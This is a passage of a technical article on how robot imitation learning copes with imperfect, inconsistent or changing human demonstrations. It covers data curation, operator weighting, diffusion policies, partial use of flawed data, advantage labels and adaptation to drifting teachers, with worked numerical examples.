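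Here $\xi$ is the demonstration, and $\tau$ is one of the robot's attempts, with $H$ steps and a result $R$ of +1 for success or −1 for failure. The term $\psi$ measures how much the log-probability of action $a'$, which the robot took in state $s'$, would rise with extra weight on the demonstrated pair $(s,a)$. A demonstration therefore scores high if it made the robot's actions in successful attempts more likely, and low if it made those in failed attempts more likely.

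Suppose the robot succeeds twice and fails once. For one demonstration, the sums divided by $H$ are 0.4 and 0.2 in the successes and 0.9 in the failure. The demonstration's score is (0.4 + 0.2 − 0.9)/3 = −0.1, so it is a candidate for removal even though it contributed to both successes.

On robomimic's tasks, Agia and colleagues trained diffusion policies that matched the best published results with less than 33 per cent of the data. They report similar gains on real robots. Their method, CUPID, needs only one saved copy of the policy and can also select new recordings to add.

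The formula describes a small change to the weight of one demonstration, but an engineer who keeps only a third of a dataset makes a very large change. Suppose only two demonstrations, nearly identical, show how to free a jammed nut. Removing either one has little effect while the other remains, so both may look dispensable, but removing both would leave the robot with no example of the skill.

Both methods also depend on the definition of success. With a 25-second limit, they could discard a slow operator's demonstrations that would be useful with a 100-second limit. If success only means that the nut is on the peg, they would not remove a demonstration for scratching the nut.

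### Weighting people by their skill

A learning method can give some people's demonstrations more weight than others' instead of discarding demonstrations, much as intervention weighting gives corrections more weight than the robot's own actions. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) introduced ILEED, which does this without labels of who is skilled. ILEED fits a policy and each person's level of expertise together, and the level can differ between states. Someone whose actions stay close to the shared policy gets a high level, and their actions then influence the policy more.

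A small calculation shows what weighting can achieve. Suppose two operators aim at the same point with independent errors whose standard deviations are 1 mm and 3 mm. If the robot averages one attempt by each with equal weights, the variance of the result is

$$\frac{1^2 + 3^2}{4} = 2.5$$

The variance is lowest when each weight is proportional to one divided by that operator's variance. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the variance is

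$$0.9^2 \times 1^2 + 0.1^2 \times 3^2 = 0.9$$

This is much better than equal weights but only slightly better than ignoring the second operator, which gives a variance of 1.

Modeling expertise separately for each state is useful because people are rarely unskilled at everything. If the second operator is as steady as the first while crossing the empty space above the table, equal weights would give a variance of 0.5 there, whereas keeping the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 from placing the nut would give 0.82.

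Weighting does not reduce a bias that both operators share. If a misleading camera angle makes both of them aim 2 mm too far to the right, the squared bias adds 4 to the expected squared error under either set of weights. The totals are 6.5 and 4.9, and bias accounts for most of the lower one.

Weighting operators by consistency can increase error. Suppose one operator has a standard deviation of 0.5 mm but always aims 2 mm to the right of the target, while another has a standard deviation of 1 mm and no bias. Weighting by consistency gives the first operator a weight of 0.8 and produces an expected squared error of 2.76 mm², compared with 1.31 mm² for equal weights and 1 mm² for the second operator alone.

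ILEED has limitations of this kind. It represents a person's skill in each state by a single number and treats mistakes as random noise. It also has no outside standard of good performance, so if four of six operators misjudge depth in the same way, the two who place the nut correctly may look like the beginners. Methods that infer a teacher's bias and reward together have the same problem. The ILEED researchers report that it learned better policies than standard imitation and estimated true skill levels accurately. But they had not yet analysed how well the estimates matched true skill in tasks where skill varies by state, which the method was built for.

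### Keeping several strategies apart

Operators may be equally skilled and use different methods. A diffusion policy can keep these methods separate, even though its training also minimises a squared error. Training adds noise to a recorded action $A_0$:

$$A_t = A_0 + \sigma_t Z$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal random number and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of noise. A neural network learns to predict the original action from the noisy one and the robot's observation. As Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, explain, the best prediction is the average of the original actions that could have produced $A_t$.

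Take again the operators who steer 30 degrees to either side of a post in equal numbers. Counting degrees to the right as positive, the best prediction is

$$30\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{30\,A_t}{\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

If the noise is 60 degrees and the noisy action points 10 degrees to the right, the prediction is 2.5 degrees to the right, close to the average of the two routes. When the noise has fallen to 10 degrees, the same noisy action gives a prediction of 29.9 degrees. The policy starts from random noise and reduces it step by step, so a small initial deviation to one side grows until the action follows one route. On another attempt, the policy may take the other route.

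With action chunking, the policy outputs several future actions at once, so it has fewer chances to switch back and forth between the routes. It chooses again after each chunk, and by then the observation has to show which side the arm is on.

These policies work well only if every strategy in the data is good enough to copy. Suppose the robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time when it grips the nut on the left and 60 per cent when it grips it on the right. If the demonstrations are split evenly between the two grips, a policy that reproduces that split will succeed 77.5 per cent of the time. More demonstrations in the same proportions won't change the split, but dropping the grip on the right would raise the success rate to 95 per cent.

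Demo-SCORE's tests provide evidence of this problem. Chen and colleagues chose diffusion policies and another type that predicts chunks of actions because both can represent varied demonstrations. The diffusion policies still failed about one time in five on the square-nut task when trained on all the data. In a second simulated task, two of the three scripted strategies sometimes put the robot's arms between the camera and the parts it had to join. This could hinder a policy that relies on the camera, though it didn't hinder the scripts. A strategy with few examples can also be harmful, because the policy may sometimes choose it without having learned it well.

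Conditioning on the operator gives the policy an extra input that identifies who made each demonstration. When the robot works alone, the engineer can set this input to the operator whose method suits the robot best. Operators no longer have to agree with one another, but each must be consistent, so this approach fails if an operator alternates between two grips. It also does not determine which operator to choose.

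### Using flawed data only where it agrees with good data

Wei, Pfaff and colleagues try to learn only the useful part of an imperfect demonstration, which can be a good plan carried out clumsily or precise movements from the wrong task. They found that slow changes carry most of the energy in robot movement signals, so noise hides the fine details of a movement before it hides the general course. A diffusion policy learns the overall plan at high noise levels and the details of the movement at low ones.

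Their method uses good data at every noise level and flawed data only at levels where it resembles the good data. To find those levels, they can train a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart after adding noise. Suppose an expert's and a novice's positions differ by 2 mm. With 20 mm of noise, even the best classifier would identify the source of a single position only 52 per cent of the time, so the novice's data would be safe to use at that level. If the expert and novice had taken routes 60 mm apart, the classifier would be right 93 per cent of the time, and it would take much more noise to make their data indistinguishable.

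In one test, a simulated robot had to sort red and blue blocks into two bins. The researchers had 50 demonstrations with the correct sorting and 200 with the bins swapped. The swapped demonstrations contained useful grasps, so the new method still trained on them, but only at low noise. Co-training, the usual alternative, trains on both sets at all noise levels with adjusted weights.

| Training data | Blocks placed in any bin | Placed blocks that were in the correct bin | All blocks sorted correctly |
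|---|---|---|---|
| Correct demonstrations only | 61.9% | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| Both sets, co-training | 87.2% | 26.0% | 22.7% |
| Swapped set at low noise only | 95.0% | 98.2% | 93.3% |

Co-training improved the robot's handling of blocks but taught it the wrong sorting. The partial method kept the improvement in handling without teaching the wrong sorting. It also did better than co-training when both policies received an extra input indicating the sorting direction, so labeling the source of each demonstration was not an adequate substitute for the partial method.

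The advantage was smaller when the flawed data had the right goal. In a maze with 50 smooth paths and 5,000 jittery ones, co-training succeeded in 99.4 per cent of attempts and the partial method in 99.5 per cent, but the partial method's policy had half the mean squared acceleration. Wei, Pfaff and colleagues also ran tests on real robots, using Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than 70 datasets, as the flawed data because it came from other tasks and settings. In a task with 35 demonstrations of its own, the partial method built towers of blocks 33 per cent taller than co-training did, over 20 attempts per policy. This result is weak evidence of how the method would handle demonstrations from clumsy operators, because the collection was not chosen for that kind of flaw.

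Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfection for Precision*, tested the idea on less precise human demonstrations. They trained a robot to plug in a 24-pin computer power connector with about 0.2 mm of clearance around each pin. They had 300 precise demonstrations by teleoperation and recorded 100 less precise ones with a hand-held gripper. They did the same with smaller datasets for plugging in a cable and sorting bolts from nuts. Each success rate comes from 60 attempts with a real robot.

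| Training data | Connector | Cable | Bolts and nuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise only | 48.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Imprecise data added at all noise levels | 33.3% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Imprecise data added at high noise only | 73.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| The same number of precise demonstrations added | 75.0% | 91.7% | 95.0% |

Mixing in the imprecise demonstrations did harm, but using them only at high noise helped almost as much as adding more precise ones. The differences between the last two rows are too small to measure with 60 attempts. On the connector task, using the imprecise data only at low noise gave 30.0 per cent, so the benefit didn't come just from using the data less often.

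The researchers also tried giving the imprecise data a lower weight at all noise levels. None of the nonzero weights they tested (0.25, 0.5 and 1) did better on the connector task than leaving the data out. If the imprecise demonstrations had only been noisier, as in the calculation with the two operators, a small positive weight should have helped. Either the best weight was below 0.25, or the hand-held gripper introduced errors that averaging couldn't remove.

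Partial use requires someone to divide the data into good and flawed sets, which is difficult when every operator does some things well. It also requires the errors to be mainly in the plan or mainly in the details. The wide detours in the AgiBot experiment affect a movement's overall course, so using those demonstrations at high noise would probably teach the robot to make detours. Wei, Pfaff and colleagues say that their method does not yet handle differences in what the robot observes, such as a new camera position. The connector experiments used only one type of robot.

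### Learning from outcomes

Imitation does not favour the better parts of the teachers' demonstrations over the worse ones. Suppose one operator grasps the nut in 90 per cent of attempts but places only half the nuts he grasps, while another grasps it in half his attempts and places 90 per cent of those he grasps. Each succeeds in 45 per cent of attempts. A robot that learned the first operator's grasp and the second's placement would succeed 81 per cent of the time, more often than either operator.

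Offline reinforcement learning tries to find such combinations by using rewards attached to recorded data, without further attempts by the robot. It relies on the reward being right instead of on the teachers having acted well. The learning problem is also harder, because the method has to estimate how good each action is. If it overestimates an action that nobody recorded, the policy may choose that action repeatedly. In robomimic's test with successes and deliberate failures, two standard algorithms of this kind did much worse than behaviour cloning.

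A more cautious approach is to imitate all the data but label the better actions. The company Physical Intelligence used this in a model that takes images and instructions as input and outputs robot actions. *π*0.6* (2025) describes the training method, called RECAP, which uses demonstrations, the robot's own experience and people's corrections:

1. A value function learns to predict how well an attempt will go from a given moment.
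2. The method compares the prediction with what followed each recorded action. The difference is the action's advantage, the quantity that a person's feedback is supposed to supply in COACH.
3. Each action gets one of two labels, depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold.
4. The policy learns to imitate the actions with their labels as an additional input.
5. When the robot works, the engineer sets the input to the label for better actions.

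Suppose a tilted nut normally ends up on the peg 60 per cent of the time. If an operator straightens it and the chance rises to 80 per cent, that action has an advantage of 20 percentage points and gets the better label. If the operator instead pushes the tilted nut down and the chance falls to 50 per cent, that action gets the worse label, even if the attempt eventually succeeds.

One can also exaggerate the difference between the two labels when the robot runs, but *π*0.6* notes that doing this too strongly can push the policy towards extreme actions and make the robot's behaviour aggressive. Wei, Pfaff and colleagues report that π0.7, a later model in the series, labels the quality of its data.

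Labels for separate moments may be important. In the Demo-SCORE comparison, a policy given a label for the outcome of each whole attempt reached 87.1 per cent, compared with 94.4 per cent for Demo-SCORE. All the original demonstrations had succeeded, so those that used unreliable strategies were also labelled as successes. A value function trained on the robot's attempts could in principle detect that a certain grip often led to failure, but the comparison did not include one.

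A robot can also learn from outcomes on tasks where its operators almost never succeed. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) chose three such tasks in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, including carrying a plate of loose tomatoes and standing a marker pen upright. A language model wrote code that limited risky commands, such as tilting the plate too far, and revised it using recordings of successes and failures. Operators succeeded in at most one of ten attempts without these limits and in seven to nine of ten with the best version of the code.

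Policies trained on these recordings, with the limits still active, succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Training on both failed and successful attempts gave better results than training on the successes alone. This seems to conflict with the strawberry task, where imitating the robot's own poor actions had ruined the policy, but here the limits may have already blocked the worst commands. Adding the failures also made the training set larger, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from the failures themselves or from having more data.

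The rules can be wrong. In the marker task, the first version of the rules slowed the operator's movements so much that it was a hindrance. After Song and colleagues let the system relax the limits, the hand stood the marker upright in nine of the next ten attempts but knocked it over while letting go. The next version held the hand still while the fingers opened.

A wrong reward can do more harm than a few bad demonstrations. Suppose 80 operators insert the nut gently in 10 seconds and 20 force it in within 4 seconds. The engineer gives 1 point for success and deducts 0.05 points per second but doesn't measure scratches. Gentle insertions then earn 0.5 points and forceful ones earn 0.8, with an average of 0.56. With the threshold at zero, only the forceful insertions get the better label because they score above average. A policy that imitated everyone would use force about 20 per cent of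 the time, whereas one that followed the label would almost always use it.

### When the teacher changes during data collection

Demo-SCORE, CUPID and ILEED don't use the order in which people recorded their demonstrations. Selecting demonstrations by outcome may still remove an improving operator's early mistakes, because the robot fails when it copies them. It won't detect a change of goal if both the old and the new behaviour count as success. ILEED assigns an improving operator one skill level per state for the whole period, although an engineer could enter the person's first and sixth weeks as two demonstrators.

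Recency weights deal with change directly. Suppose each demonstration counts $\lambda$ times as much as the next one, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If the operator's random error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the position the operator aims for moves by a distance $d$ per demonstration, the expected squared difference between the weighted average and the latest aim is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda} + \left(\frac{d\,\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right)^2$$

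once there are enough demonstrations for the oldest ones to have almost no weight. The first term is random error, which shrinks when the average includes more of the past. The second is the lag behind the operator, which grows. The table uses a standard deviation of 4 mm.

| $\lambda$ | Error with no drift | Error with a drift of 0.1 mm per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 mm² | 5.3 mm² |
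| 0.9 | 0.8 mm² | 1.7 mm² |
| 0.98 | 0.2 mm² | 24.2 mm² |

The weights that work best for a steady operator work worst for a drifting one, so an engineer needs some estimate of the drift before choosing them. Recency weights also do harm if the drift comes from fatigue.

Session labels work like operator labels. During training, the policy receives the week in which each demonstration was recorded as an input. When the robot is deployed, the engineer sets that input to the most recent week in the data. The policy can still learn whatever hasn't changed from old demonstrations, but the latest session must contain enough data for it to learn what has.

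Change detection discards data only after there is evidence that something has changed. A program could measure how far each new demonstration lies from the policy's predictions, add that distance minus 1.5 mm to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Suppose the distance averages 1 mm and rises to 2 mm after the operator adopts a new grip. If the alarm is set at a total of 3 mm, it will go off after about six demonstrations with the new grip. A new nut or a moved camera would trigger the same alarm, so the engineer would still have to find the cause.

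Some researchers have tested adaptation directly by changing a simulated person's behaviour. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) did this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup together. The program uses a record of its last five games with the current partner to choose its actions, and each new game replaces the oldest. Its parameters stay fixed, so it adapts only through this record. The five-game limit is a form of recency weighting with a sharp cutoff.

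The researchers switched between simulated partners with three different preferences, such as moving constantly or avoiding dishes. After a switch, the program took one to six games, 3.67 on average, to return to its usual score with the new partner. In three of the six cases it took five or six games, about as long as the old partner takes to disappear from the record. Keeping more than five games in the record made performance worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to outdated information.

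The switching test measured how fast the program returned to its own normal performance, not whether adapting made it better than the alternatives. Without switches, in the same kitchen layout, a single policy trained with many partners averaged 41.1 and the adapting program averaged 38.3, a difference within the variation between training runs. The adapting program did clearly better in layouts that required closer coordination.

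In *Robot See, Robot Do*, Mehta (2025) tested how a robot responds when a simulated person suddenly changes what they are teaching it. The robot updates its estimate of the person's goal after every correction. Mehta's method, StROL, adds a learned term to this update so that a wider range of imperfect corrections leads the robot to infer the same goal. For example, several slightly different pushes might all teach the robot to carry a cup around a laptop instead of over it.

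The simulated person gave five corrections and switched to another task after the second. StROL ended with less regret than the other learning rules. However, the robot had both tasks on its list in advance, so it only had to recognise which one the person now wanted. In another simulation, the person taught a task that was not on the list. When Mehta gave the added term ten times the weight of the original rule, StROL did significantly worse than the methods it was meant to improve on.

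In both experiments, preferences changed abruptly and stayed fixed before and after the switch. An operator who improves over six weeks changes gradually, and may also get tired within each session. Wang and colleagues also had 36 people play Overcooked with their program and three others, for eight consecutive rounds with each. Their program earned the highest average score, 63.5 compared with 53.0 for the next best, and half the participants chose it as their favourite partner. Participants could change how they played, but the study measured scores and opinions, so it doesn't show how much they changed or whether the program did better because it adapted to those changes.
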